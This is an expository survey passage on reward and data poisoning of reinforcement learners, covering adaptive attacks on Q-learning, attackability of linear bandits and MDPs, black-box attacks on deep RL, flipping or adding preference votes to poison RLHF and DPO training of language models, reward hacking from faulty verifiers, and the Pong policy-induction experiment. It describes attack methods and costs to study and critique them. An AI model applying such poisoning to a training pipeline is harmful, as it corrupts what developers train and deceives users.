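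An adaptive attack uses the victim's current estimates to choose the rewards it reports. When the victim takes an action the attacker wants, the attacker reports a reward high enough to make that action the preferred one at once. After an unwanted action, it reports a reward low enough that the victim no longer prefers that action. The attacker can therefore lead the victim to the far-left state, teach it to walk into the wall there, and then teach it the target actions in the states nearer the start. The order matters because a victim that had already learned to go right in the second state would rarely reach the first.

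| Attack | Largest change allowed (Δ) | Average steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, refined by reinforcement learning | 1 | 13 |

The figure for the fixed attack is not far above the 8,000 steps of waiting, so most of its steps are probably spent waiting. The comparison is uneven because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by five times as much. Zhang and colleagues found by simulation that their adaptive attack needs a Δ of about 1 on this task to work as designed. But a larger Δ barely helps fixed attacks. When both kinds of attacker had a Δ of 2, on rows of three to twelve states, the number of steps grew exponentially with the number of states for the fixed attack and roughly linearly for the adaptive attack. With Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones, so an attacker gains from watching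 the victim only if it can also make large changes.

The proof that adaptive attacks take polynomial time also requires that the attacker target only a few states, at most about the logarithm of the total number. Each extra target state multiplies the time bound by the number of actions divided by the probability of exploring. With two actions and exploration on one step in ten, that factor is 20.

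### When false rewards are not enough

Many reward signals have a fixed range. A customer's rating, for instance, can't fall below the lowest number of stars. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires every reward that reaches the learner to lie between 0 and 1, like the true rewards. It also forbids the attacker to alter a reward when the learner takes the target action, since otherwise the attacker would have to keep altering rewards for as long as the learner took that action.

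Under these rules, the attacker cannot induce every policy. In the paper's counterexample, an agent in one of two rooms can stay or move to the other room, and each run lasts two steps.

| | Reward for staying | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.25 | 1 |
| Room B | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to stay in whichever room it is in. If the agent starts in room A and stays twice, its return is 0.5. If it moves to room B and then stays there, its return is at least 0.6, even if the attacker reports a reward of 0 for the move. The attacker can't change the 0.6 because staying in room B is a target action. So the agent always has a reason to leave room A.

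An attacker who can override actions but not rewards also fails. If the attacker makes the agent stay when it has chosen to move, the agent collects 0.25 for its "move" and another 0.25 for staying. This equals what the target policy earns, and the attack succeeds only if the target policy earns more.

The attacker can succeed by combining the two kinds of tampering. Whenever the agent chooses an unwanted action, the attacker makes it carry out the target action and reports a reward of 0. Choosing to move from room A then returns 0 + 0.25, which is less than 0.5. Rangi and colleagues prove that this works for any target policy in any environment whose average rewards are above zero, even if the attacker doesn't know those rewards or the transition probabilities. The proof covers learners whose regret, the total return lost compared with the best policy, grows roughly as √T over T episodes.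 The total amount of tampering in the attack then also grows roughly as √T. It can't be much lower in general, because at least one learner withstands any total amount of tampering that grows more slowly than √T.

If the rewards have no fixed range, the attacker can succeed without overriding actions, by reporting a penalty so large that nothing later in the episode could make up for it. The total manipulation is again about √T.

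The counterexample rules out only attacks that change the rewards by a small total amount. Suppose the attacker breaks the rule about target actions and raises the reward for staying in room A from 0.25 to 0.31. Staying twice then returns 0.62, which is more than the 0.6 from moving. The attacker would have to add 0.12 in reward in every episode that starts in room A, for as long as the agent keeps learning.

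### Environments that resist cheap attacks

The way a learner generalises can also protect it. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021) studies bandits, which are tasks with a single state in which the learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, or arms. An ordinary bandit learner estimates each arm's reward separately, and an attacker can always fool it with a small total change to the rewards by reporting low rewards for every arm except the target. In a linear bandit, each arm has a list of known features, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates only the weights, so what it learns from one arm changes its estimates for the others.

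Their example has three arms with the features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the arms' rewards are 1, 3 and 1. The attacker wants the learner to choose the arm with features (0, 1). To keep the total change in rewards small, the attacker has to leave that arm's reward at 1, which fixes the second weight at 1. If the first weight is α, the other two arms have rewards of 2 + α and 2 − α. These add up to 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more for any α, and the target arm cannot be the best.

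Without the arm with features (−1, 2), the attacker could make the learner estimate the weights as (−2, 1). The arm with features (1, 2) would then appear to have a reward of 0, and the target, with its true reward of 1, would appear best. The arm with features (−1, 2) protects the learner even though it is no better than the target.

Wang and colleagues call an environment attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack can make the learner choose the target in all but a sublinear number of rounds while keeping the total change to the rewards sublinear. A sublinear quantity grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Environments that are not attackable are now called intrinsically robust.

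The name can mislead, because the definition only requires that one no-regret learner resists every attack that makes a small total change to the rewards. In the three-arm example, LinUCB, a standard learner that uses the features, resists these attacks. A learner that ignored the features and kept a separate average for each arm would also be a no-regret learner, but an attacker could fool it as easily as in an ordinary bandit. The protection therefore depends on both the environment and a learner that uses its structure.

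In 2026, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended this analysis to tasks with several steps. They study linear MDPs, in which a list of d features φ(s, a) describes each action in each state, and both the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. An ordinary table of states and actions is a special case with one feature for every entry. The attacker replaces the true reward weights θ with weights θ†, and the following program measures how far ahead it can put the target policy:

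maximise ε, subject to

Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every action a other than π†(s)

φ(s, π†(s)) · θ† = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ

‖θ†‖ ≤ √d

Q† is the table of Q-values under the altered rewards. The program has separate weights for each step of an episode, and the constraints on Q-values and target rewards apply only in states that the target policy visits. The inequality requires the target action's Q-value to exceed that of every other action by a margin. The equation leaves the reward for every target action unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards once the learner follows the target policy. The limit on the size of θ† prevents the attacker from using arbitrarily large rewards. The task is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin, ε\*, is above zero. Since the program is convex, standard software can solve it for a task with finitely many states and actions.

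If ε\* is positive, the attack follows from the solution. The attacker reports true rewards while the learner follows the target policy and altered ones when it deviates. Each episode with a deviation then adds at least ε\* to the learner's regret, so a learner with total regret R can deviate in at most R/ε\* episodes. For example, if regret over T episodes is √T and ε\* is 0.1, the learner deviates in at most 10,000 of a million episodes. The attacker changes the rewards by a bounded amount in each of these episodes, so the total change is sublinear in T.

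The proof for negative ε\* is by contradiction and uses LSVI-UCB, a learner that fits Q-values to the features and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose an attacker could make it follow the target policy nearly all the time while altering only a vanishing share of the rewards. The learner would then receive a huge number of rewards along the target path, almost all of them unaltered, so its estimates there would have to be nearly correct. To keep choosing the target actions, it would also have to rank them highest. Together, these conditions would yield altered weights that meet all the constraints with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative ε\*.

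The main text describes this learner as the plain version, but the appendix proof adds a regularisation term that grows with time. It is still a no-regret learner, but its proved regret grows as T^(3/4) rather than √T. The case ε\* = 0 has only a short argument, limited to the kind of attack that the program describes.

The program as written also doesn't keep altered rewards within a fixed range. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that it gives a margin of −0.1 for the two-room example of Rangi and colleagues, which is the 0.5 from staying minus the 0.6 from moving. That is correct if altered rewards must lie between 0 and 1 and runs can start in either room. But the program's size limit for this task is √4 = 2, which lets the attacker report a reward of −1 for moving, and that makes the target policy the best one. And if every run starts in room A, the target policy never visits room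 B, so the attacker can change the 0.6.

### Is Δ₃ the true threshold?

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also connect their program to the earlier work on Q-learning. They replace the limit on the size of θ† with the limit Δ on each change, and state that the margin is then ε\* = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ). This would make Δ₃ the critical value, below which no attack succeeds. But Zhang and colleagues had reported successful attacks on the five-state row with Δ = 0.1, which is below Δ₃ = 0.132, and had concluded that their thresholds were not tight.

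The two papers define cost and success differently. In the 2020 paper, the attacker's only cost is the number of steps before the victim permanently adopts the target policy, so the attacker can keep altering every reward forever without adding to it. In the 2026 paper, the cost is the sum of all the changes to the rewards, and an attack fails if that sum grows in proportion to the length of training.

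In the task with one state and two actions, an attacker with Δ = 0.6 can report a reward of 0.4 for the good action and 0.6 for the bad one. The victim then adopts the bad action, so the attack succeeds by the 2020 definition. It fails by the 2026 definition because the attacker has to change the reward by 0.6 on nearly every step. To succeed by that definition, the attacker would have to leave the bad action's reward at 0 and lower the good action's reward from 1 to below 0, which requires a Δ above 1. The threshold is therefore 0.5 under the 2020 definition and 1 under the 2026 definition, and Δ₃, at 0.95, matches neither.

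The different definitions explain why the papers can disagree about a particular attack, but they don't justify treating Δ₃ as a critical value. The appendix to the 2026 paper derives an upper limit on the margin, 2Δ/(1 − γ) − 2Δ₃/(1 + γ), and then replaces it with 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), which does not follow. An attack does exist, in the 2020 sense, whenever Δ is above Δ₃, but Zhang and colleagues had already proved that. Their appendix also notes that the smallest Δ at which a fixed attack can work is below Δ₃.

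For the five-state row, that smallest value is about 0.103. At Δ = 0.1, even if the attacker raises the reward for walking into the wall and lowers the reward for every step towards the goal as much as it can, the wall is worth 0 and the goal about 0.04, so a victim with accurate estimates would go to the goal. The success that Zhang and colleagues measured at Δ = 0.1 is therefore probably due to the experiment's length as well as the looseness of Δ₃. They ran it for 100,000 steps with a constant learning rate of 0.9, whereas the theorems assume a shrinking rate and unlimited time. A victim that usually heads for the goal seldom returns to the far-left state, so a wrong estimate there can last for thousands of steps.

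### Testing the prediction on simulated tasks

Few practical tasks are linear in any obvious features, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their program using CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task is approximately linear. In four standard simulated tasks, the attacker aimed to make a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah run backwards, a car in a valley climb the wrong hill, a pendulum stay out sideways at 90 degrees, and an agent on a frozen lake miss its goal.

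The training involves chance, so repeated runs on the same task produced different features, which the program sometimes classed differently. For each task, the researchers collected 100 versions that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust. They then attacked every version for up to 20,000 episodes and checked how the victim behaved.

| Task | Attack succeeded where the program predicted success | Attack failed where the program predicted failure |
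|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |
| Frozen Lake | 98% | 93% |

A separate check tested whether the attacker's changes to the rewards decreased over time. They did in every version classed as attackable. In the versions classed as robust, they failed to decrease in 92 to 95% of cases on the first three tasks and in all cases on Frozen Lake.

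These rates of agreement are high, but some of the measures are generous. To judge whether the total change to the rewards grew sublinearly, the researchers fitted a straight line to the start of each run and checked whether later totals fell below it. An attacker who halved the initial rate of changes and then held it steady would pass, although the total would still grow linearly. On Frozen Lake, the attack counts as successful if the agent doesn't reach its original goal, so an agent that had learned nothing would also count as a success. The paper's graphs compare the victim with the target policy by the distance between their neural networks' weights, which is a poor guide because networks with very different weights can behave identically. The percentages in the table are based on behaviour, so they avoid this problem.

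The failures are harder to interpret than the successes. In the versions classed as robust, the attacker used the program's solution, which by definition could not make the target policy outperform the others. Another kind of attack might have done better. The researchers also stopped the feature training early and adjusted its settings by hand to get enough versions of each class. Some of the robust versions may have had poor features that made any policy hard to learn, including the target.

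The program classed the same pendulum as attackable or robust depending on the features that CTRL had found, although the pendulum can't be both. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge in their theory section that a verdict on the learned features may not hold for the original task. Their conclusion still describes intrinsic robustness as "a strong safeguard" in applied systems, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support.

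Their last experiment tested how easily noise changes a verdict. They generated linear tasks with 20 states and five actions, added noise to the quantities that the program uses, and checked whether ε\* kept its sign. When ε\* was more than 0.1 from zero, the verdict survived noise in the rewards in at least 98% of tasks. When ε\* was within 0.1 of zero, moderate noise in the rewards left 73% of verdicts unchanged, and the strongest noise left 60%. Noise in the transition probabilities changed no verdicts. Even low levels of noise in the features often changed them, and a trainer would have to learn the features from data before using the program on a real task.

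## Do reward attacks work on deep networks and language models?

Most of the attackers in the previous section knew the environment, and some could read the victim's estimates. Few real attackers would know as much. For example, a seller who posts fake reviews to raise a product's ranking in an online shop knows little about the market and less about the ranking algorithm. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* and prove that an attacker who starts out knowing neither the environment nor the learner can still install a target policy if there are many learners to attack.

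### Learning about the environment from the victims

In their setting, L learners take turns in the same environment for T steps each, as copies of an autopilot or a virtual assistant might. The attacker sees every state, action and reward, and can change the rewards. Its cost is an average over all the steps:

Cost = (1/LT) Σ ( |r − r′| + λ · [a ≠ π†(s)] )

where r is the true reward, r′ is the one the learner receives, and the square bracket equals 1 when the learner does not take the target action and 0 when it does. λ sets how much the attacker minds such a step.

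An attacker who knew the environment would leave the rewards for target actions alone and lower the others by just enough. In the warehouse, where the attacker wants the cart to turn left at the junction, a right turn is worth 9 and a left turn 5, so the penalty for turning right has to be a little more than 4. In general the smallest sufficient penalty is

Δ\*(s, a) = max(0, Q†(s, a) − V†(s) + ε/μ(s))

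V†(s) is the return from following the target policy from state s, and Q†(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and then following the target policy. The last term is a safety margin, which is larger for states the learner seldom visits because a wrong action there reduces the learner's overall return only slightly.

An attacker who doesn't know the 9 and the 5 can learn them from the first few learners' exploration. The attacker replaces every reward with a coin toss, 1 or 0, so that all actions are equally good. The learner can't tell this in advance. If it neglected some action, it would also neglect it in an environment where that action was slightly better than the rest, and would miss the best policy there. A learner that performs well in every environment must therefore try every action in every state. The more precise the learner's guarantee, the more often it has to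 try each one, so an efficient learner collects more data for the attacker than a poor one.

From these data the attacker works out a range for each value and plans for the worst case. If a right turn is worth between 8.5 and 9.5 and a left turn between 4.8 and 5.2, the penalty has to exceed 9.5 − 4.8 = 4.7. The attacker goes on exploring until its uncertainty adds no more than a chosen amount m to any penalty, and then attacks all the remaining learners. With probability at least 1 − 4p, the average cost is at most

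(k₀/L) · (‖R‖ + σ√(2 log(2k₀T/p)) + 1 + λ) + (‖Δ\*‖ + λ + m) · N(T)/T

k₀ bounds the number of learners used for exploration, ‖R‖ is the largest expected reward, σ measures the noise in the rewards, ‖Δ\*‖ is the largest penalty, and N(T) bounds the number of clearly inferior actions that a learner takes in T steps. The first part shrinks as the number of learners L grows, because k₀ grows only logarithmically with L. The second part shrinks as T grows, because a no-regret learner takes clearly inferior actions less and less often. If the attacker knew the environment from the start, only the second part would remain, without the m.

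The proof requires every policy to visit every state with some probability. The warehouse doesn't satisfy this condition, since a cart that always turns left at the junction never enters the aisle. The constants are also very large. Under the paper's stopping rule, the attacker would have to see every action in every state more than 400 million times before it stopped exploring, even in a task with two states and two actions, if rewards span 10, noise has size 1, γ = 0.9, there are a thousand learners, p = 0.05 and m = 1. The theorem shows that an attacker's ignorance does not protect a learner in principle, but Rakhsha and colleagues offer no experiments showing that the attack is practical.

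### A fixed penalty against deep learners

Counting visits is hopeless when the states are camera images or joint angles. Xu and Singh (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do without exploration altogether. Their attacker knows which states and actions are possible and sees each step as it happens. It knows nothing about the environment's dynamics, the true reward function, the learning algorithm or the victim's network, and it keeps no record of the past. At each step it subtracts

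Δ · d(a, π†(s))

from the reward. With a short list of actions, the distance d is 0 if the victim takes the target action and 1 otherwise. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, d rises from 0 to 1 as the action moves away from the target. Xu and Singh call this the adaptive target attack, but the penalty does not depend on what the victim has learned so far. In the terms of the previous section it is a fixed attack.

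The attacker no longer has to estimate any Q-values, but it must guess Δ. In the warehouse, a Δ of 5 would be enough. A Δ of 3 would leave the right turn worth 6, still more than the left turn's 5, so the cart would keep turning right even though the attacker took 3 off its reward on every run. In Xu and Singh's experiments, some very small penalties likewise left the victim behaving almost as it did without an attack. A larger penalty doesn't always add up to a larger total change in reward, because the victim incurs it less often.

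They judge an attack by the average distance between the victim's actions and the target actions, the largest change to any reward (Δ), and the total change (C). If the victim's average distance from the best actions in the altered environment is at most δ, except with probability p, then its average distance from the target actions is at most δ + p, and C is at most (δ + p)TΔ. This assumes that Δ is large enough to make the target policy the best one and that the victim can learn it. An attacker with no knowledge of the environment can't check either assumption beforehand, so the evidence for the attack comes mainly from the experiments.

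The main experiments used two standard simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, the victim was a form of deep Q-learning that trained for 240,000 steps. In HalfCheetah, it was TD3, a method for continuous actions, which trained for 600,000 steps. The target policies ranged from random behaviour to expert driving or running. An attacker might choose an expert target because a policy can score well and still do something its trainer doesn't want, and the trainer is then less likely to notice. Unless the total budget was very small, the victims mostly took actions close to those of the target policy.

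Xu and Singh also tried adding a bonus for target actions to the penalty for other actions. With the same limit on the total change, this did worse. The combined attack changed the reward at every step and reached the limit early, after which the true rewards corrected the victim. Under the penalty-only attack, the victim rarely tries other actions by the time the limit is reached, so it rarely receives the true rewards that would correct it.

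Although the total changes to the rewards were small, some individual changes were large. The largest penalty in Mountain Car was 3, where the standard reward is −1 per step, so a trainer who checked the range of rewards would have seen values as low as −4. The learners attacked in these experiments also had no defence against poisoning. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) presented an earlier attack that altered rewards on only a small fraction of steps, but its aim was to make the agent perform badly, not to install a chosen policy. The targeted attack appeared in a journal as *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025), with a proved lower bound on its efficiency.

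### Poisoned records and cautious learners

An online attacker can keep the victim away from good behaviour. If the victim learns offline, the dataset already contains any good behaviour that was recorded, and the attacker can only change the rewards attached to it. Offline learners are also designed to avoid actions that the data don't cover, because they can't try them out.

*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) introduces the policy contrast attack, which exploits the caution of offline learners. Any competent offline learner will look for the best policy that the data support, so the attacker can predict roughly what it will do without knowing its algorithm. The attacker trains its own agents on the data to find one bad policy and several good ones. It then raises the recorded rewards for actions close to the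 bad policy's and lowers those for actions close to the good policies'. The attacker wants the learner to perform poorly in general rather than adopt a particular target policy.

The most important comparison is with random damage. Earlier tests of robust offline learners reversed the signs of randomly chosen rewards. Xu and colleagues gave their attacker the same total budget as randomly reversing the rewards in 30% of the records, and tested three common learning methods on data from simulated robots. In the table, 0 is roughly the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. "Replay" data come from the training history of a middling agent.

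| Data and learner | True rewards | 30% reversed at random | Policy contrast attack | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, middling and expert data, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, middling and expert data, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay data, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, middling data, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, replay data, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
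| Hopper, replay data, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

Over the six datasets, the policy contrast attack lowered the total score by 32%, and random reversal lowered it by 15%. Most of the damage from random reversal came from the Hopper replay data, so a researcher who tested only on the other five datasets might have concluded that the learner was nearly immune. The policy contrast attack wasn't always the strongest. On the HalfCheetah replay data, one of two attacks that Xu and colleagues adapted from online learning cut the score to 1.7.

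The medium-quality Walker2D data are an exception, because the learner kept more than 80% of its score even when the attacker reversed every reward. A single policy had collected all of these data, so a cautious learner probably had little else to imitate. A dataset that covers only acceptable behaviour may protect a learner from any change to the rewards, but it also limits how much the learner can improve.

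Xu and colleagues trained four ordinary learners on the same poisoned Hopper data, and one of them, AWAC, performed much better than the others. They did not test a method designed to resist poisoning. Tightening the limit on each change, while keeping the total the same, made the attack slightly more effective because the attacker could spread its changes over more records. The attacker needs the whole dataset, so someone who supplies only part of it could not carry out the attack.

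### When the signal is a choice between two answers

Companies that train language models often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The prompt serves as the state and the answer as the action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers first fit a reward model to these choices. It assigns each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer a to answer a′ is

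σ(r(a) − r(a′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 is preferred with a probability of about 88%. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model (the reference model). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It replaces r(a) with β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and β is a constant. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely than they were in the reference model.

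An attacker who can't edit a numerical reward may still be able to change which answer won. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses DPO on a fixed dataset in which the attacker can swap the winner and loser of existing comparisons. The attacker solves this problem:

minimise the number of flipped comparisons, subject to ‖π̂ − π†‖₁ ≤ ε

where π̂ is the policy that DPO learns from the altered data, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the differences between the two policies' probabilities.

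The analysis relies on a flip always having the same effect. Suppose the model's current scores give the recorded winner a probability p of winning. The comparison then pulls the model towards the winner with strength 1 − p, which is weak when p is high. After a flip, it pulls towards the other answer with strength p, so the total pull changes by (1 − p) + p = 1, whatever p is. This holds exactly for log-linear policies, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features and learn only the weights. Each flip shifts their gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, by β times the difference between the two answers' features.

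Suppose 100 people compare a polite answer with a rude one and 80 prefer the polite one. The attacker wants training to leave the model unchanged. At the reference model, every comparison has p = ½, so the honest data pull towards politeness with strength 80 × ½ − 20 × ½ = 30. Flipping one vote from polite to rude reduces this pull by 1, so the attacker needs 30 flips, which leave the votes split 50–50.

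In general, if g† is the gradient of the honest training loss at the target weights, the changes that the flips make to the gradient must add up to −g†. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so a single flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, and an exact attack needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. The true number can be higher. If the difference between the feature vectors of the polite and rude answers has length 1, the formula gives 15 flips, but the attack needs 30.

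Real answers differ in many ways at once, and a flip that makes a model ruder might also make it more long-winded. Finding the smallest suitable set of flips is NP-hard in general, and there may be no such set at all, because the attacker can only use comparisons that are already in the data. The directions of the shifts matter as much as their size. If they all point the same way, 10 flips move the gradient ten times as far as one flip. If they are all at right angles to one another, it takes 100 flips to cover the same distance. The paper uses this to prove that some attacks are impossible. No set of K flips can bring the gradient at the target weights within ε of zero if

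(‖g†‖ − ε)² > b²(K + cK(K − 1))

where b is the length of the longest shift and c, between 0 and 1, is the greatest similarity in direction between any two shifts. A trainer who wants to resist flips would thus prefer comparisons that differ from one another. Failing this test does not mean that an attack exists. Passing it doesn't quite settle the matter either, because the test concerns one particular set of weights, and other weights may give a similar policy.

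The experiments used log-linear models that were trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They started with a chosen set of flips, computed the target those flips would produce, and tested whether two search algorithms could recover the flips from the target alone. When 7 of 50 comparisons were flipped, both algorithms identified exactly those 7. The more thorough algorithm took 0.7 seconds, and the simpler one took about 0.0001 seconds. The policy trained on the flipped data was about 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy trained on unflipped data.

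An attacker can therefore find a good set of flips quickly if one exists. The experiments can't show how often one exists, because the researchers built each target from a set of flips that worked. Seven flips were also 14% of the data. A full language model learns its features as well as the weights on them, so the effect of a flip changes during training and the attacker's calculations would no longer be exact.

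### Adding comparisons

An attacker who can't alter existing votes may be able to submit new ones. In the example, the attacker would need 60 extra votes for the rude answer, twice the number of flips needed, to bring the score to 80–80. If there were twice as many honest votes, split the same way, the attacker would need 120.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study this attack for both RLHF and DPO in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker knows everything about the training and can write a pair of answers with any difference in features it wants. It tries to add as few comparisons as possible.

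The number is easiest to find when the attacker supplies the entire dataset. Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of features, and the attacker wants the weights to be ω†. Training penalises large weights, with a strength λ that pulls them towards zero. The attacker submits n copies of one comparison, in which the winner leads by x at the target weights. The pull of the comparisons balances the penalty when

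n · x/(1 + eˣ) = λ‖ω†‖²

The fraction x/(1 + eˣ) is small when the lead x is small, and also when x is large, because the reward model then already fits the comparison and barely changes in response. The fraction is at most about 0.28, so the attacker needs at least λ‖ω†‖²/0.28 comparisons. With λ = 1 and ‖ω†‖ = 2, the minimum is 15 copies of the same comparison.

Nika and colleagues give a number of comparisons that, when added to honest data, is always enough to attack RLHF. This number grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. It is only an upper limit on what the attacker needs, so a smaller attack may work, and if the honest data already lead to the target policy, the attacker needs no comparisons. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* mistakenly treats the upper limit as the number required.

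Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to RLHF, as the target moves further from the reference model. They base this on a lower limit for DPO of roughly λD²/0.28 − n̄ added comparisons, where D is the distance between the target's weights and the reference model's, and n̄ is the number of honest comparisons. For a large dataset, this limit can easily be negative, which makes it uninformative. With λ = 1 and 10,000 honest comparisons, for example, it is positive only if D exceeds about 53. Nika and colleagues argue that targets usually lie far from the reference model, but they report no experiments measuring how far.

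### Errors that nobody planned

Language models also learn from automatic checks called verifiers, such as tests that run a program, and anyone who can tamper with a verifier can poison the rewards it produces. Even without tampering, verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and a model may learn to earn rewards by giving those answers. This is called reward hacking, and it differs from poisoning because nobody chose the errors or the resulting policy.

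Researchers disagree about how much harm such errors do. Plesner and colleagues found that errors in up to 20% of checks made almost no difference, while Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could slow training, stall it or make it collapse. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), who contrast these findings in *Wrong the Same Way*, suspect that the number of errors matters less than whether the same wrong answer passes on many different questions.

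An experiment tested this with a very small language model that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 questions, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. In some versions each question had its own wrong answer, and in others many questions shared one, but the verifier's error rate was always the same. Before training with the verifier's rewards, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one question, training reduced that share to 2.5%, and the model then answered 97% of questions correctly. When the same wrong answer was accepted for every question, the share rose to 16% and accuracy was 84%.

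The difference arises because all the questions train the same weights. Training on a question whose check rejects a wrong answer makes the model less likely to give that answer on other questions too, and training on one whose check accepts it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model, the difference disappeared. The average was 16%, but the ten runs varied widely, with five ending below the original 13% and one reaching 56%. The effect was clear with larger training steps, where the share rose by 60 percentage points.

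The same holds for repairs to a verifier. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of errors. Making the verifier reject the wrong answer that had passed everywhere left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than making it reject the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate with larger training steps. The policy contrast attack on offline data also did more harm than random reversals of the same total size. A trainer who measures only the error rate of a reward signal may therefore misjudge the danger, whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. However, Li and colleagues' model has only about 100,000 parameters, and they planted the wrong answers in its early training, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

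### Cases outside the laboratory

All the attacks in this section took place in a simulator, on a public dataset or in a proof. The seller with the fake reviews is hypothetical. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted in 2016, is a real case, and Vassilev and colleagues count it as poisoning. But it is a doubtful example of an attack on reinforcement learning, because Tay updated itself from what people wrote to it, which a program can do without any reward. Zhang's chatbot, which treats the mood of a reply as its reward, is a sketch and does not describe how Tay worked.

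Tay shows that members of the public will feed harmful material to a learning system if they can, but not that anyone has used false rewards to install a chosen policy in a working product. Such a case might be hard to recognise, because a ranking system that favours a seller because of fake reviews behaves much like one that favours the seller because real customers liked its products.

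## Can an attacker install a policy without touching the rewards?

A trainer can often protect the rewards. A video game's score, for example, is stored inside the game program, and an attacker who can alter the image on the screen may be unable to change the score. But the agent also learns from what it sees, where its actions lead and how other agents behave. Researchers have tried to steer agents through each of these.

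### The Pong experiment

Behzadan and Munir carried out the first policy induction experiment in 2017, on an agent learning the video game Pong. The victim was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes the last four frames of the game as input and estimates the Q-value of moving the paddle up, moving it down or keeping it still. The agent received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while play continued.

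As in the cart's Q-learning, each update moves the estimate for an action towards a target value:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q̂(s′, a′)

where Q̂ is an older copy of the network, which the program refreshes at intervals so that y doesn't shift with every update. In Pong, r is 0 at nearly every step, so y consists almost entirely of the older copy's valuation of the next screen, s′. An attacker who alters that screen can therefore change y while every reward stays genuine.

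Suppose the warehouse cart learns in this way from its camera. When it turns right at the junction and enters the aisle, y should be 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If an attacker alters the image of the aisle so that the older copy's estimate for the best turn there drops to 5, y falls to 4.5. The cart then learns to turn left instead, because the left turn is worth 5.

To find such alterations, Behzadan and Munir used adversarial examples, which are inputs that look unchanged to a person but make a neural network respond differently. Calculating one normally requires the network's weights, but their attacker knows only the victim's input format and reward function, and roughly how often the program refreshes the older copy. The attacker therefore trains a substitute network on the victim's stream of experience and designs the alterations to fool it. This is enough if adversarial examples transfer, meaning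 that an input that fools one network also fools another that has learned the same task.

To test this, they took copies of the victim's network at regular intervals during training and drew 100 observations at random from its memory. For each one, they tried to alter the next screen so that the network would prefer a different, randomly chosen action. One standard method succeeded every time, and another's success rate fell by about one percent for every 100,000 observations the victim had trained on. They then showed the altered screens to a second network, and more than 70% of them affected it too.

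The second network had a similar design to the first and had trained on the same memory, so this was an easy test of transfer. A real attacker would have to guess the victim's design. An altered screen also counted as a success if it affected the second network at all, even if the network didn't choose the action the attacker wanted.

Behzadan and Munir trained an agent with the rewards reversed, so that it learned to lose, and used its policy as the target policy. While the victim trained, the attacker looked up the losing agent's action for each new screen and altered the pixels until the substitute model chose that action. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed learner and stayed there. *Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) also describes this experiment and reports that the two learners diverged after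 12 epochs.

### Did the victim learn the target policy?

Behzadan and Munir concluded that DQNs are vulnerable to policy induction. But they measured only the reward, and the target policy was to lose. An agent that moves its paddle at random also loses at Pong, so the false screens might have ruined the victim's training without teaching it the target policy.

The victim might also have lost without learning anything from the attack. It chose its actions from the altered screens, which the attacker had designed to make the losing action look best. A fully trained agent could lose in the same way, even if its weights did not change. This fits Behzadan and Munir's expectation that the victim will perform the action suggested by the altered screens more often as it explores less.

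Another doubt is that some of the attacker's alterations may have misled the victim at that moment while hardly changing y. The attacker chose them by which action had the highest estimate, but the formula for y uses the largest estimate for the next screen, whichever action it belongs to.

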